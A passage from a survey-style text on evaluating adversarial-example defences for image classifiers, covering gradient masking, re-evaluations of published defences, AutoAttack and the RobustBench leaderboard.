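These methods need the model's scores, so a saturated softmax can defeat them too. The Boundary Attack needs only the final label. It starts from an image that the model already gets wrong and moves it towards the original, rejecting any step that restores the correct label. Carlini and colleagues report that it often finds changes nearly as small as those from the best white-box attacks, but black-box attacks in general may take more than 100,000 queries. Gradient-free attacks do worst against randomised defences, because the answers to two queries may differ by chance.

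In a transfer attack, the evaluator uses a substitute model's gradients to build adversarial examples, then submits them to the defended model. This often works because different networks tend to make the same mistakes. The attack doesn't use the defended model's gradients, so masking them doesn't block it.

The result of a transfer attack depends heavily on the substitute model. White-box PGD reduced the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network from 87.3% to 45.8%. Examples built on an independently trained copy reduced it only to 64.2%, and those built on a version without adversarial training reduced it only to 86.0%. An evaluator who ran only the last of these attacks would have greatly overestimated the network's robustness.

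Whether adversarial examples transfer also depends on how far they go past the decision boundary. The original evaluation of JPEG compression in the table used a method that attacks the unprotected network and stops as soon as the label changes. Its examples barely crossed the boundary, and compression reversed many of the misclassifications. Carlini and Wagner recommend building examples that the substitute misclassifies with high confidence, because these are more likely to transfer.

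Against a defence with useful gradients, both kinds of attack should do worse than a good white-box attack, so they are mainly useful in an evaluation for checking the white-box attack. Carlini and colleagues advise comparing attacks image by image, because two attacks with the same average success may succeed on different images. If two attacks each fool the model on 40 of 100 images, and 20 of those images are the same for both, the model withstands both attacks on only 40 images.

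### Five warning signs

Comparisons of this kind are the basis of five warning signs of masking that Athalye and colleagues described:

| Warning sign | Why it points to a poor search |
|---|---|
| A one-step attack beats an iterative one | The iterative attack has the same budget and more information, so it has probably got stuck |
| A black-box attack beats a white-box attack | A white-box adversary could run the same black-box attack |
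| An attack with no limit on the change succeeds on fewer than 100% of images | The adversary could replace the image with one from another class |
| Random sampling finds errors that gradient attacks miss | Following a useful gradient should be far more efficient than guessing |
| A larger budget does not increase the success rate | The larger perturbation set contains every change in the smaller one, and usually many more errors |

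Thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training showed the second sign. Its accuracy was 80% against its developers' white-box attack but only 67% against examples transferred from another network. *Busting the Paper Ballot* reported the last sign in one network, where AutoPGD's success did not rise steadily with the budget.

*Keep It Real* (2025) used a related test on defences that compress an image before classifying it. Replacing one defence's gradient with random noise left the attack about as effective as before. The original gradient evidently contained little useful information, so the paper attributed the defence's apparent robustness to masking.

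### Masking that passes the tests

A warning sign is good evidence of a poor search, but a search that produces no warning signs may still be poor. Athalye and colleagues noted that their list of signs might not cover every case, but many later papers treated a defence as free of masking if it showed none of them.

Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, found a counterexample in parametric noise injection, a defence that adds random noise to a network's weights or to the outputs of its layers. It had shown none of the five signs in its developers' own tests. Popovic and colleagues trained networks with and without the noise on 100 ImageNet classes, using adversarial training for both. These are the accuracies for one version at ε = 4/255, with PGD running for ten steps:

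| Network | One step | One step, averaged gradient | PGD | PGD, averaged gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without noise | 61.72% | not needed | 50.94% | not needed |
| With noise in the weights | 71.24% | 60.64% | 60.60% | 44.50% |

Under ordinary PGD, the noise seems to add almost ten percentage points to the network's score. Averaging the gradient over 25 random draws removes the gain and leaves the noisy network below the one without noise. The same reversal occurred in all 16 noisy networks tested, including six based on a transformer and trained on all 1,000 classes. The comparison is not perfectly equal, since each averaged step uses up to 25 times as much computation, and longer attacks would probably lower the scores of both kinds of network. But the noise clearly did not provide as much robustness as it appeared to under ordinary PGD.

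The table also suggests why the signs did not reveal the problem. Noise made every gradient less accurate but not useless, so ten steps still did better than one. The signs are good for detecting an attack that has broken down completely, but this attack was only weaker than it should have been. A single step with an averaged gradient did as much damage as ten ordinary steps.

Popovic and colleagues recommend adding averaged gradients to the tests, but warn that even these may miss some masking. Researchers still rely on the older signs of masking. For example, *Fluently Lying* (2026), a study of an object detector, argues that masking does not explain its results, partly because transfer attacks did worse than white-box ones. It leaves a full adaptive evaluation to future work.

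### Looking for faults inside the attack

The five signs compare the final results of different attacks. Pintor and colleagues instead record what happens during a single attack and run automatic checks for six kinds of failure:

| Failure | Automatic check | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Missing gradient | The gradient is zero or its computation returns an error | BPDA |
| Noisy gradient | The loss changes by at least 10% on average at 100 random points within an ℓ2 distance of 0.001 | Averaged gradients |
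| Discarded success | The search found an error, but its final point is not one | Return the best point found |
| Unfinished search | The last ten steps account for at least 1% of the total improvement in the loss | More steps or larger ones |
| Incomplete target | The result fools the substitute but not the full defence | An attack on the whole defence |
| Search stuck in a flat region | An attack with no limit on the change fails | A different loss |

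The checks flagged problems in the original attacks on all seven defences in the earlier table, and fixing those problems produced the results in its last column. None of the checks flagged the PGD attacks on two control models, an undefended network with 0% robust accuracy and an adversarially trained one with 48%. The procedure is only partly automatic, because someone still has to design a loss that covers the whole defence or guides the search out of a flat region.

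A corrected attack may still contain undiscovered errors. After the attack on k-winners-take-all was corrected, two checks still flagged problems on some images, so the defense's 9% accuracy under attack could fall further. Pintor and colleagues compare their checks to software testing, which can reveal known kinds of bugs but cannot prove that a program has none.

Pintor and colleagues also used AutoPGD to test six defences from leading conferences and journals. On every model, the attack failed on at least two of ten sampled images even with no limit on how much it could change the image, and on one model it failed on all ten. They therefore call these evaluations unreliable. Their judgement is about the attacks, since they did not go on to find lower scores for the six models. An attack may get stuck on an image where the model is also robust within the normal budget, and then a better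 search would not change the model's score.

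## What happened when published defences were attacked again

Researchers usually re-evaluate a published defence by designing an attack for it and comparing the accuracy that remains with the accuracy its developers reported. Carlini and Wagner did this for ten detectors in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*. Early in 2018, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, and Athalye and colleagues reached similar conclusions about defences for image classifiers. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) then tested thirteen newer defences, most of which their own developers had already tested with adaptive attacks. The defences in these studies come mainly from three leading machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS.

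| Sample | How the researchers chose it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ten detectors, 2017 | The first seven papers on detection | All ten evaded, one only with much larger changes |
| Five defences, 2018 | Illustrations of different approaches | Four fell to 10% accuracy or less, one held |
| Nine defences, 2018 | ICLR 2018 papers without proofs that claimed white-box robustness | Six fell completely, one partly, two held |
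| Thirteen defences, 2020 | Conference papers covering different ideas | All thirteen fell well short of their claims |

### What counts as a break

Athalye and colleagues tested each of the nine defences under the threat model in its own paper, because an attack refutes a defence's claim only if it stays within that model. Larger changes to the images would often have fooled the defences more easily. One defence can rebuild an image from patches of clean images, and its developers replied that it might be stronger against an adversary who lacks full information about the rebuilding. They may be right, but the attack tested the defence against a different adversary.

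Athalye and colleagues do not accept limits on computing time as part of a threat model. They argue that a defence that takes ten seconds to fool is no more robust than one that takes one second.

When a defence is randomised, evaluators have to decide how often an attack must work to count as a success. Athalye and colleagues also counted an image as broken only if the model got it wrong ten times out of ten. Tramèr and colleagues studied a classifier that draws random numbers each time it classifies an image. It misclassified unmodified MNIST digits 5% to 10% of the time, so an adversary who needed only one mistake could submit the same digit repeatedly. At a 5% error rate, fourteen submissions give a better than even chance of at least one mistake. Whether this counts as a break depends on whether the threat model allows retries, which few papers on randomised defences specify.

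An attack that works only on an idealised version of a defence does not count as a break. Defense-GAN replaces each image with the closest one that a generative network can produce. Athalye and colleagues first attacked it by searching only among images from that network. They found an adversarial example for every digit they attacked, at about one and a half times the distance from the original image that an attack needs without the defence. A perfect replacement step would have left these examples unchanged, but the actual one shifted them slightly, and the attack stopped working. A different attack on the actual program left an accuracy of 55%, so Defense-GAN counts as only partly broken, even though the idea behind it had failed.

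### Detectors that recognised particular attacks

A detector looks for a property that separates adversarial examples from ordinary images, but that property may belong only to the attack that produced the examples. Carlini and Wagner therefore tested the ten detectors against three kinds of adversary: one who did not know a detector was present, one who knew all its parameters, and one who knew how it worked but had to train a copy on other data.

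Six of the ten detectors did much worse than their developers had reported, even when the attacker did not know a detector was in use, because Carlini and Wagner used a stronger attack. One detector, which uses the inner layers of a CIFAR-10 network, caught 99% of the examples from simple attacks such as the fast gradient sign method. Against the stronger attack it caught 81%, and it also rejected 28% of ordinary images.

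Another detector relied on a difference between adversarial and ordinary images that was real, but only on MNIST. MNIST digits sit in the middle of the frame, so the pixels along the border are nearly always exactly zero, and standard attacks change them slightly. Carlini and Wagner found no such difference on CIFAR-10, where images fill the frame. Even on MNIST, an adversary who knows about the detector can leave the border pixels unchanged.

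Two of the detectors that used neural networks caught about 98% of the stronger attack's examples on MNIST when the adversary did not know about them, but the attack succeeded every time once the adversary did. It treated "adversarial" as an eleventh label and searched for inputs that would be classified as neither adversarial nor the correct digit. The average ℓ2 change rose only from 2.05 to about 2.3.

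Of the ten detectors Carlini and Wagner attacked, the most resistant ran the network repeatedly with randomly chosen neurons switched off and rejected an image if the answers varied too much. The first attack designed for it failed, and the detector still caught 60% of the adversarial examples. An evaluator who stopped there would have reported a fairly successful defence. Carlini and Wagner found that the measure of variation used in their attack changed too abruptly for the search to balance it against the size of the change to the image. They then searched for an image that many fixed versions of the network would all give the same wrong label, and this succeeded 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10, the new attack needed changes about five times as large as without the detector, though people still couldn't see them. Carlini and Wagner call this detector the only one of the ten that was not completely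 broken.

They had to rebuild seven of the ten detectors because the developers had released no code, so a developer could object that the attack had defeated a poor copy of the detector. Later studies are less open to this objection. In the 2020 study, for example, Tramèr and colleagues could use the developers' own code for all thirteen defences.

Other detectors had the same weakness. Uesato and colleagues tested one that uses a generative model to estimate how probable an image is and flags improbable ones. It caught 99.7% of ordinary PGD examples while rejecting 1% of natural images. When they added the estimated probability to the attack's objective, the detector caught none. The generative model assigned the new adversarial images higher probabilities than the natural images they came from. Athalye and colleagues defeated a detector based on distances between neighbouring images without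 needing an adaptive attack. It passed 97% of examples that the classifier got wrong with high confidence, almost the same share as for unmodified images. Its developers had said that they did not intend it as a defence, although they had also reported that their own attack on it failed.

### Scores against a weak attack

Uesato and colleagues gave a name to the error in such scores. The *obscurity* of a model to a given attack is its true adversarial risk minus the risk measured with that attack:

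obscurity = true adversarial risk − measured adversarial risk

A model's obscurity to an attack can be measured as the gap between its reported accuracy under that attack and its true robust accuracy. A stronger attack gives a lower bound on this gap. If a model scores 75% against one attack and 0% against another within the same perturbation budget, the gap for the weaker attack is at least 75 percentage points.

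One defence that won a public competition at NeurIPS used a network to remove adversarial changes from an image before classification. In the competition, it did well against more than 100 attacks by opponents who did not know which defence they faced. The developers' white-box test used examples built on the unprotected classifier. In Uesato and colleagues' version of that test, the defence kept 75% accuracy on ImageNet with a perturbation budget of 2/255. Because the cleaning network had a usable gradient, they then ran PGD, an existing technique, through it and the classifier together, and accuracy fell to zero. The competition result was still valid for opponents who did not know which defence they faced.

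Uesato and colleagues suggest asking whether an evaluation would have found adversarial examples if any existed. This is easier to judge than whether a model is robust. A transfer attack often would not find them, however long it runs.

The table covers eight of the nine ICLR defences, all except the detector based on neighbouring images. Its CIFAR-10 figures are for an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031 unless otherwise noted.

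| Defence | Dataset | Claimed accuracy | Re-measured accuracy | Main flaw in the original test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% | Weak attack on a step function |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% | The same attack, also used in training |
| Input transformations | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% | No gradient through the transformations |
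| Random switching-off of neurons | CIFAR-10 | one-step attack only | 0% | One step, based on one random draw |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% | Attack fitted to a few fixed patterns |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% | No attack through the purifier |
| Defense-GAN | MNIST | over 95% | 55% | Gradient lost in a long loop |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 47% | None found |
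| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10, ε = 0.015 | 16% | 15% | None found |

The developers of several of these defences had considered the stronger attack and ruled it out. The developers of random resizing called an attack over many random patterns "computationally impossible" and doubted that it would converge. Athalye and colleagues ran such an attack by averaging gradients, and accuracy fell to zero even under the ten-out-of-ten rule. PixelDefend's developers dismissed an attack that computed gradients through their purifier because it would take too much computation and the gradients would vanish. Replacing the purifier with a simple approximation in the gradient calculation avoided both problems.

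Uesato and colleagues also tested PixelDefend and the resizing defence, so their results can be used as a check. They attacked PixelDefend without using its gradients and measured 10% accuracy, against 9% in Athalye and colleagues' study. For random resizing they measured 1%, at a smaller budget. The two teams used different attacks and partly different implementations, so a mistake in one team's code probably doesn't explain such low scores. The scores before the new attacks agree less well. Uesato and colleagues started from 75% for PixelDefend, the result of an attack on another network, while Athalye and colleagues quote a claim of 46%. The size of a reported drop therefore depends on which original figure the evaluator chooses, so the remaining accuracy is more useful.

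### Thirteen defences and their own adaptive attacks

Developers responded to these results by testing more carefully. Tramèr and colleagues estimate that the share of defences tested with adaptive attacks grew from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020, though their own case notes mention three of the thirteen papers without an explicit adaptive attack. The new tests were still not good enough. These are the results for the defences with directly comparable figures on CIFAR-10, with an ℓ∞ budget of about 8/255 except for ensemble diversity, where it was 0.01:

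| Defence | Original attack | New attack | Main flaw in the original attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-winners-take-all with adversarial training | 50% | 0.16% | Gradient valid only very close to the image |
| Ensemble diversity | 48.4% | 0% | Too few steps, and too small |
| Error-correcting codes | 57% | under 5% | Rounding errors in the gradient |
| New training loss (Max-Mahalanobis) | 24% | under 0.5% | Loss unsuited to the model's logits |
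| Mixup inference | 57% | 43.9% | Averaged finished examples, not gradients |
| ME-Net with adversarial training | 50% | 32% | Ignored the random masking of pixels |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training, separate classifier | 30% | 11% | Objective rewarded useless changes |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training, detectors only | 55% | 37% | Objective rewarded useless changes |

Some defences, such as ensemble diversity, could be broken just by searching more thoroughly for adversarial examples. Others each required an attack designed for that defence, and three of them show why these attacks were not interchangeable.

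In k-winners-take-all, each layer keeps only its largest outputs and sets the others to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which outputs are largest, so the loss is almost flat for a short distance and then jumps. The gradient reflects the flat part but not the jump. Tramèr and colleagues first ran PGD for 400 steps instead of the original 40, and it seemed to find errors only by chance. They then averaged the gradient over 20,000 random points around the image at every step to estimate the slope of the loss over a wider area. A hundred such steps reduced the adversarially trained version's accuracy under attack from 50% to 0.16% and the ordinary version's from 13.1% to zero.

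*The Odds are Odd* detects adversarial images by adding random noise to an image and comparing the logits with and without it. PGD produces images that the classifier gets wrong with unusually high confidence, and minimum-distance attacks stop just past the decision boundary, where a little noise changes the classifier's answer. The detector flags both kinds of image as abnormal. Its developers had tried PGD with averaging over the noise, which made the answers stable but left the confidence too high. More averaging would not have defeated the detector, because the attack had the wrong objective.

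Tramèr and colleagues instead picked an ordinary image of another class and altered the input until its logits matched that image's logits. The classifier then gives the wrong answer with the same confidence it has on the ordinary image. This attack always fooled the classifier, and the detector, whose claimed detection rate was 71.4%, caught 17% of the altered inputs. When they also averaged over the noise while matching the logits, the detector caught none.

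Asymmetrical adversarial training had useful gradients and had been tested sensibly, and Tramèr and colleagues at first expected it to withstand their attacks. The defence trains one detector per class to recognise genuine members of that class and reject altered images of the others. In one version, a separate classifier picks a class, and that class's detector accepts or rejects the image. In the other, the defence picks the class whose detector gives the highest score.

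The developers attacked the detector-only version by trying to raise the highest score among the wrong classes. Suppose the detectors for cat, dog and frog give scores of 3, 2 and 1 to a picture of a cat. If the attack raises all three by 4, its objective improves from 2 to 6, but the answer is still "cat", now with a score of 7. The attack on the version with a separate classifier had a related fault. Once the classifier labelled the image "dog", the attack might keep raising the frog detector's score, although only the dog detector's score determined whether the image was accepted.

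The new attack chose one wrong class, made the system prefer that class and then raised only the score from that class's detector. It repeated this for each of the nine wrong classes and kept the best result. With 5% of ordinary images rejected, accuracy fell from 55% to 37% for one version of the defence and from 30% to 11% for the other. Doubling the number of steps and adding ten restarts lowered accuracy by only about one more percentage point, so Tramèr and colleagues think it is unlikely to fall much further. They acknowledge that this is a judgement, because there is no proof of the defence's robustness.

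"On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses" argues against relying on a single standard attack because, for any attack, someone can build a fragile defence that stops it. AutoAttack, an automatic suite of attacks, had been used on four of the paper's thirteen defences and only partly defeated two that the paper's hand-made attacks broke completely. Fragile defences can also stop adaptive attacks that were designed for earlier defences, and several developers had reused such an attack without changing it to suit their own design.

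### Damage to adversarial training

A re-evaluation can also show whether a defence adds anything to the model underneath it. Mixup inference blends the input with other images and averages the model's predictions. Its accuracy under attack fell from 57% to 43.9% when Tramèr and colleagues re-evaluated it, while the same network without it scored 42.5%. They had cut their attack short because it required so much computation, and a longer one might have removed this small difference, so the blending may have contributed nothing.

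Other defences made adversarial training less effective. Thermometer encoding with adversarial training kept 30% accuracy under attack, while adversarial training alone gives about 50% in the same setting. ME-Net, which deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image, kept 32% with adversarial training, while the same type of network scores over 40% without ME-Net. Such defences probably hamper the attack used in training, so the model doesn't learn to resist strong adversarial examples.

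ME-Net also shows that a failed defence may contain a useful idea. Tramèr and colleagues removed its reconstruction step and attacked the remaining classifier, which had not been trained on adversarial examples. They could not reduce its accuracy below 10%, whereas an ordinary network's accuracy would fall to zero in most cases. They stress that their attacks refute the reported scores but do not show that the underlying techniques are worthless.

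### Coding errors and errors of method

In most of the failures so far, the code worked as the developers intended, but the attack did not suit the defence. The clearest case of a coding error is SABRE, a defence accepted at the 2024 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading security conference. Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, noticed signs of gradient masking in SABRE's evaluation and traced them to a bug in the evaluation code. Changing one line reduced SABRE's robust accuracy to 0%.

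The developers replied with a modified defence that contained a component missing from their paper. Carlini found a second bug, and changing one more line took the accuracy below the baseline. The developers changed the defence again, and he reduced its accuracy to 0% by disabling one line during the attack. In a further version, they undid many of the earlier changes and added new components. He broke that version by putting a minus sign in front of one of the attack's settings.

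A defence repaired after a break should be tested with a new adaptive attack, because its developers now know which attack they have to stop. Athalye and colleagues compare this new attack to testing a model on data it has not seen. Rerunning the old attack is like testing the model on its training data. Each revised version of SABRE failed once someone attacked that version.

A less obvious bug affected the defence based on error-correcting codes, which combines several networks that each answer a yes-or-no question about the image. The implementation took logarithms of numbers extremely close to zero, fed them into a softmax and took a logarithm again, which made the gradient unreliable. Removing these steps lowered accuracy from 57% to under 20%, and routine improvements to the attack lowered it to under 5%. The original paper reported nearly 40% accuracy at a budget of 0.5, where no classifier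 can beat guessing. This was a clue that the evaluation was flawed, although the paper cited the shape of its accuracy curve as evidence against masking.

Even without an attack, a similar check would have exposed a false claim about MNIST. A defence that compresses images was said to keep over 75% accuracy when an adversary changed up to 55 pixels, but earlier work had found that changing 25 pixels could be enough to make people read a different digit. Tramèr and colleagues fooled the defence with a median change of 14.8 pixels, about the same as for an unprotected network.

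It isn't always clear which kind of error occurred. In the evaluation of *Turning a Weakness into a Strength*, PGD used the raw gradient instead of its sign. Tramèr and colleagues suspected a bug, but the developers replied that they had left the sign out on purpose. The paper on Mixup inference described one attack in its appendix, but the code ran a weaker one. For a detector of altered speech recordings, the developers described an attack that should have worked but often failed. They did not release its code, so Tramèr and colleagues wrote their own version from the description, and it succeeded every time. It needed a median change of 46 steps on a scale of 65,536, compared with 41 for the undefended system. They suspect a fault in the original program but could not confirm it.

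### Defences that adapt to each input

In the later paper *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) re-evaluated a range of defences that run an optimisation for every image they classify. None was significantly more robust than ordinary, static defences, and some made the underlying model both weaker and slower. Croce and colleagues still consider the approach promising and give recommendations for testing it.

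*Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) found that the defence masked gradients and was much less robust than its developers had claimed. The original evidence had seemed better than most. The defence had scored well, but not implausibly well, against AutoAttack. When its developers allowed large changes, the attack produced pictures in which people could recognise the target class. This suggested that the gradients were useful and that the model relied on features people also use, as adversarially trained models tend to. The 2024 paper compares the case with ME-Net, which also produced meaningful pictures but had little robustness.

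This weakens an argument that evaluators have used. Tramèr and colleagues cited meaningful pictures as one reason to think that their result for asymmetrical adversarial training was close to the true value. Their other reasons still stand, but a readable gradient at large distances is evidently weak evidence that an attack works well within a small budget.

### How far the results generalise

In 2019, Carlini and colleagues wrote that most papers proposing defences "are quickly shown to be incorrect". The studies fit that judgement, but they don't give a failure rate for defences in general. If the thirteen defences tested in 2020 had been a random sample, thirteen failures would imply with 95% confidence that at least 79% of such defences overstate their robustness. But Tramèr and colleagues chose them for variety and took only one defence for each idea, so an idea that appeared in twenty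 papers counted no more than one that appeared once. They did report every defence they had selected, not only those their attacks broke.

The ICLR study is closer to a complete count, because Athalye and colleagues left out only two papers with proofs and one that claimed only black-box robustness. Seven of the nine defences they tested failed, but that result covers only one conference in one year. Uesato and colleagues picked four defences that they expected to fail, and also tested adversarial training, which they did not expect to fail. Single cases such as SABRE are the weakest evidence of how often defences fail, since researchers are more likely to attack a defence that looks suspicious and more likely to write a paper if the attack succeeds.

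Nicholas Carlini wrote or co-wrote three of the four larger studies and the paper on SABRE. Other people have confirmed many of the results, which reduces the concern that a small group of attackers could share a bias or repeat a mistake. The developers of twelve of the thirteen defences agreed that the attacks worked, and the remaining team did not answer. Another group independently published a very similar attack on *The Odds are Odd*. A successful attack is also easy to verify, because anyone with the model can run it on the altered image and check the answer and the size of the change.

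There is no comparable check for an attack that fails. Athalye and colleagues could not reduce the claimed accuracy of adversarial training on CIFAR-10. They measured 47%, slightly above the 46% in the original paper. Uesato and colleagues tried an attack that doesn't use gradients, in case the training had hidden them. It did worse than PGD, leaving accuracy at 51% compared with 47%, and found errors that PGD had missed on only 0.2% of images. They call this evidence "far from conclusive". The result makes severe gradient masking in these networks unlikely, but both methods search step by step from a nearby starting point, so both could have missed errors that are hard to reach this way.

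## Shared benchmarks and automatic attack suites

Designing an attack for a single defence takes an expert's time, and researchers publish defences much faster than anyone can attack them by hand. In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) put the number of papers on adversarial examples at more than 3,000. A shared test can run the same strong attacks on every model, though it cannot study each design closely. The most widely used shared test for image classifiers is AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, designed to work without tuning by the user. They had found that even developers who tried to follow published advice on evaluation could get scores that were too high.

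### Four attacks with fixed settings

AutoAttack runs four attacks in sequence, and each tries only the images that the earlier attacks failed to make the model misclassify. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail.

The first two are versions of AutoPGD, which adjusts its own step size. With a budget of 8/255, it starts with steps of 16/255, large enough to cross the whole allowed range at once. In a run of 100 steps, it checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if it kept the step size at the last check and the highest loss it has found has not increased since. After each halving, it restarts from the best point so far, so the search moves from exploring the perturbation set to refining one part of it. AutoPGD's only free parameter is the number of steps,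 which AutoAttack fixes.

One version uses cross-entropy. The other uses a loss that Croce and Hein call the difference of logits ratio:

DLR = −(z_y − highest other logit) / (z₁ − z₃)

Here z_y is the logit of the correct label, and z₁ and z₃ are the highest and third-highest logits. If the correct label has a logit of 10 and the next two are 8 and 5, the loss is −2/5 = −0.4. Multiplying every logit by 100 gives −200/500, which is still −0.4, so inflating the logits, as defensive distillation did, can't disable this attack. AutoAttack uses a targeted form of this loss and tries the nine highest-scoring wrong labels in turn, which covers every wrong label on CIFAR-10.

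The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that causes an error. At each step, it treats the boundary between the correct label and one wrong label as flat and moves towards it. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It queries the model up to 5,000 times, making random changes to the image and keeping those that bring the model closer to an error.

Croce and Hein chose such different attacks because each fails badly on some models. The table shows the robust accuracies they measured on four CIFAR-10 networks at a budget of about 8/255. The networks in the last three rows are named after the researchers who proposed them.

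| Network | AutoPGD, cross-entropy | AutoPGD, logit ratio | FAB | Square | All four | Developers' figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% | 47.04% |
| Pang | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% | 31.4% |
| Wang and Zhang | 69.62% | 29.73% | 29.10% | 66.77% | 26.93% | 66.9% |
| Xiao | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% | 52.4% |

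Attacks that use the cross-entropy loss hardly lower the accuracy of Pang's network, while attacks that use the logit ratio cause an error on every image. FAB finds no adversarial examples for Xiao's network, so accuracy stays at its clean value of 79.28%. On Wang and Zhang's network, the four attacks together lower accuracy by two percentage points more than the best single attack, because they succeed on partly different images.

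### What AutoAttack found

Croce and Hein tested more than 50 models from 35 papers. AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper for all but one of the 49 deterministic models. The difference exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models and 30 points for eight. For the exception, AutoAttack's figure was 0.03 points higher than the original paper's, which came from running PGD with 180 restarts of 200 steps. That takes far more computation than AutoAttack.

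The new measurements changed the ranking. The two CIFAR-10 networks whose developers had reported the highest robust accuracies at 8/255, 68.7% and 66.9%, scored 36.45% and 26.93% under AutoAttack, well below Mądry and colleagues' much older network. The network from *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019) ranked first with 59.53%, down from a reported 62.5%. Anyone who had chosen a method by its published score would probably have picked one of the weaker ones.

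The choice of loss mattered more than the step size. On 43 networks trained for ℓ∞ robustness, the best fixed-step version of PGD with cross-entropy left an average accuracy of 54.84%. Letting AutoPGD choose the step size reduced this to 54.00%, and also replacing cross-entropy with the logit ratio reduced it to 48.53%.

Developers trained one MNIST network for certification and proved that its robust accuracy was at least 93.32% at ε = 0.3. AutoAttack measured 93.96%, so it overestimated the true value by at most 0.64 percentage points.

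Croce and Hein also tested models that use random numbers, with a modified suite that averages 20 gradients at each step. In seven of nine tests, it brought accuracy more than ten points below the reported figure. They still present AutoAttack as the minimum test for a new defence, not the strongest possible attack.

### RobustBench and its entry rules

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack. Its organisers run the attack themselves. Developers must publish a paper about their method and share the trained network, although they may list a provisional score before sharing the network. The ℓ∞ budget is 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 4/255 on ImageNet, so scores on different datasets are not comparable.

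The rules exclude classifiers that have zero gradients for most inputs, draw random numbers or run an optimisation loop on every image. These properties correspond closely to the three forms of obfuscated gradients that Athalye and colleagues described. Special attacks exist for such defences, but they usually need adjusting by hand, and no standard version has worked reliably across many designs. Croce and colleagues therefore restricted entries to keep the ranking reliable. They acknowledge that this may bias the leaderboard and plan to relax the rules if a dependable standard test appears.

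RobustBench also accepts results from other attacks. If one of them finds more errors than AutoAttack, the leaderboard lists the lower accuracy in a separate column. AutoAttack prints a warning when Square Attack lowers the accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks have finished, since this is a sign of gradient masking.

Xiao's network prompted this warning, which is useful only if someone then runs a better attack. AutoAttack had already exposed most of the original overestimate, but its figure of 18.50% was still too high. Croce and colleagues reduced the accuracy to 7.40% simply by restarting Square Attack 30 times instead of running it once.

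### Scores since 2017

Mądry and colleagues' network is a good reference point because many people have attacked it. Early tests put its accuracy under attack at 46% to 47%, and AutoAttack gave 44.04% in 2020. By 2021, the two best attacks on the leaderboard's page for this network differed by only 0.03 percentage points. Several years of stronger attacks lowered the figure very little, though this doesn't prove that few errors remain undiscovered. Croce and colleagues warn that researchers may have started to fit new attacks to this network, and recommend testing attacks on many models.

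The top networks in later rankings score much higher. The 2023 figures in this table come from an old copy of the leaderboard on Carlini's website. All the scores are for CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, 2017 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Best in Croce and Hein's comparison, 2019 | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| Top of the leaderboard, 2021 | 92.23% | 66.58% |
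| Top of the leaderboard, 2023 | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

By April 2026, the network that had come first in Croce and Hein's comparison ranked 36th on RobustBench. Most of the progress came from refining adversarial training. Croce and colleagues found in 2021 that the best entries were all still variants of it, improved by extra training data, early stopping and averaging the weights over the course of training.

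ImageNet scores have risen too. The one ImageNet network trained for ℓ∞ robustness that Croce and Hein tested had 63.4% accuracy on clean images and 27.6% under AutoAttack at 4/255. The best of ten ImageNet networks compared by Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, had 53.9% at the same perturbation size. Both robust accuracies were measured on 1,000 images, and the ten networks were a selection rather than the top of the leaderboard.

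The leaderboard ranks only robust networks, so it doesn't show how much robust training lowers clean accuracy. *VanillaBench* (2026) adds ordinary networks for comparison. The newest robust models are closer to them in clean accuracy than early ones were, but a substantial gap remains, especially on CIFAR-100.

### How far scaling can go

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, studied how much further larger networks and more data could raise the CIFAR-10 score. They fitted formulas that predict robust accuracy from network size and the amount and quality of training data, much of which came from image generators. They found from these formulas that earlier leading networks had used more computation than their robustness required. By balancing network size and data better, they beat the previous record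 with 20% less computation to train the network and 70% less to run it. Their best model reached the 73.71% in the table.

The same formulas predict that robust accuracy will rise slowly and level off at about 90%. To find out why, Bartoldson and colleagues showed people the attacked images that had fooled their best network. They estimate that human accuracy would also level off near 90%, because some of the images no longer looked like their original class. If people would correctly classify every attacked image that the network got right, about ten of the network's 26 percentage points of error come from images that no longer match their official label.

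This qualifies the usual assumption that a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 is too small to change the correct label. That may be true of most changes of that size, but an attack on a robust network searches for the few that do the most damage, and some of these make the picture look like something else. The human test was small, so the 90% figure is rough. If it is about right, 100% is the wrong target for this benchmark, because a network could reach it only by giving some answers that people consider wrong.

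### Testing the attacks

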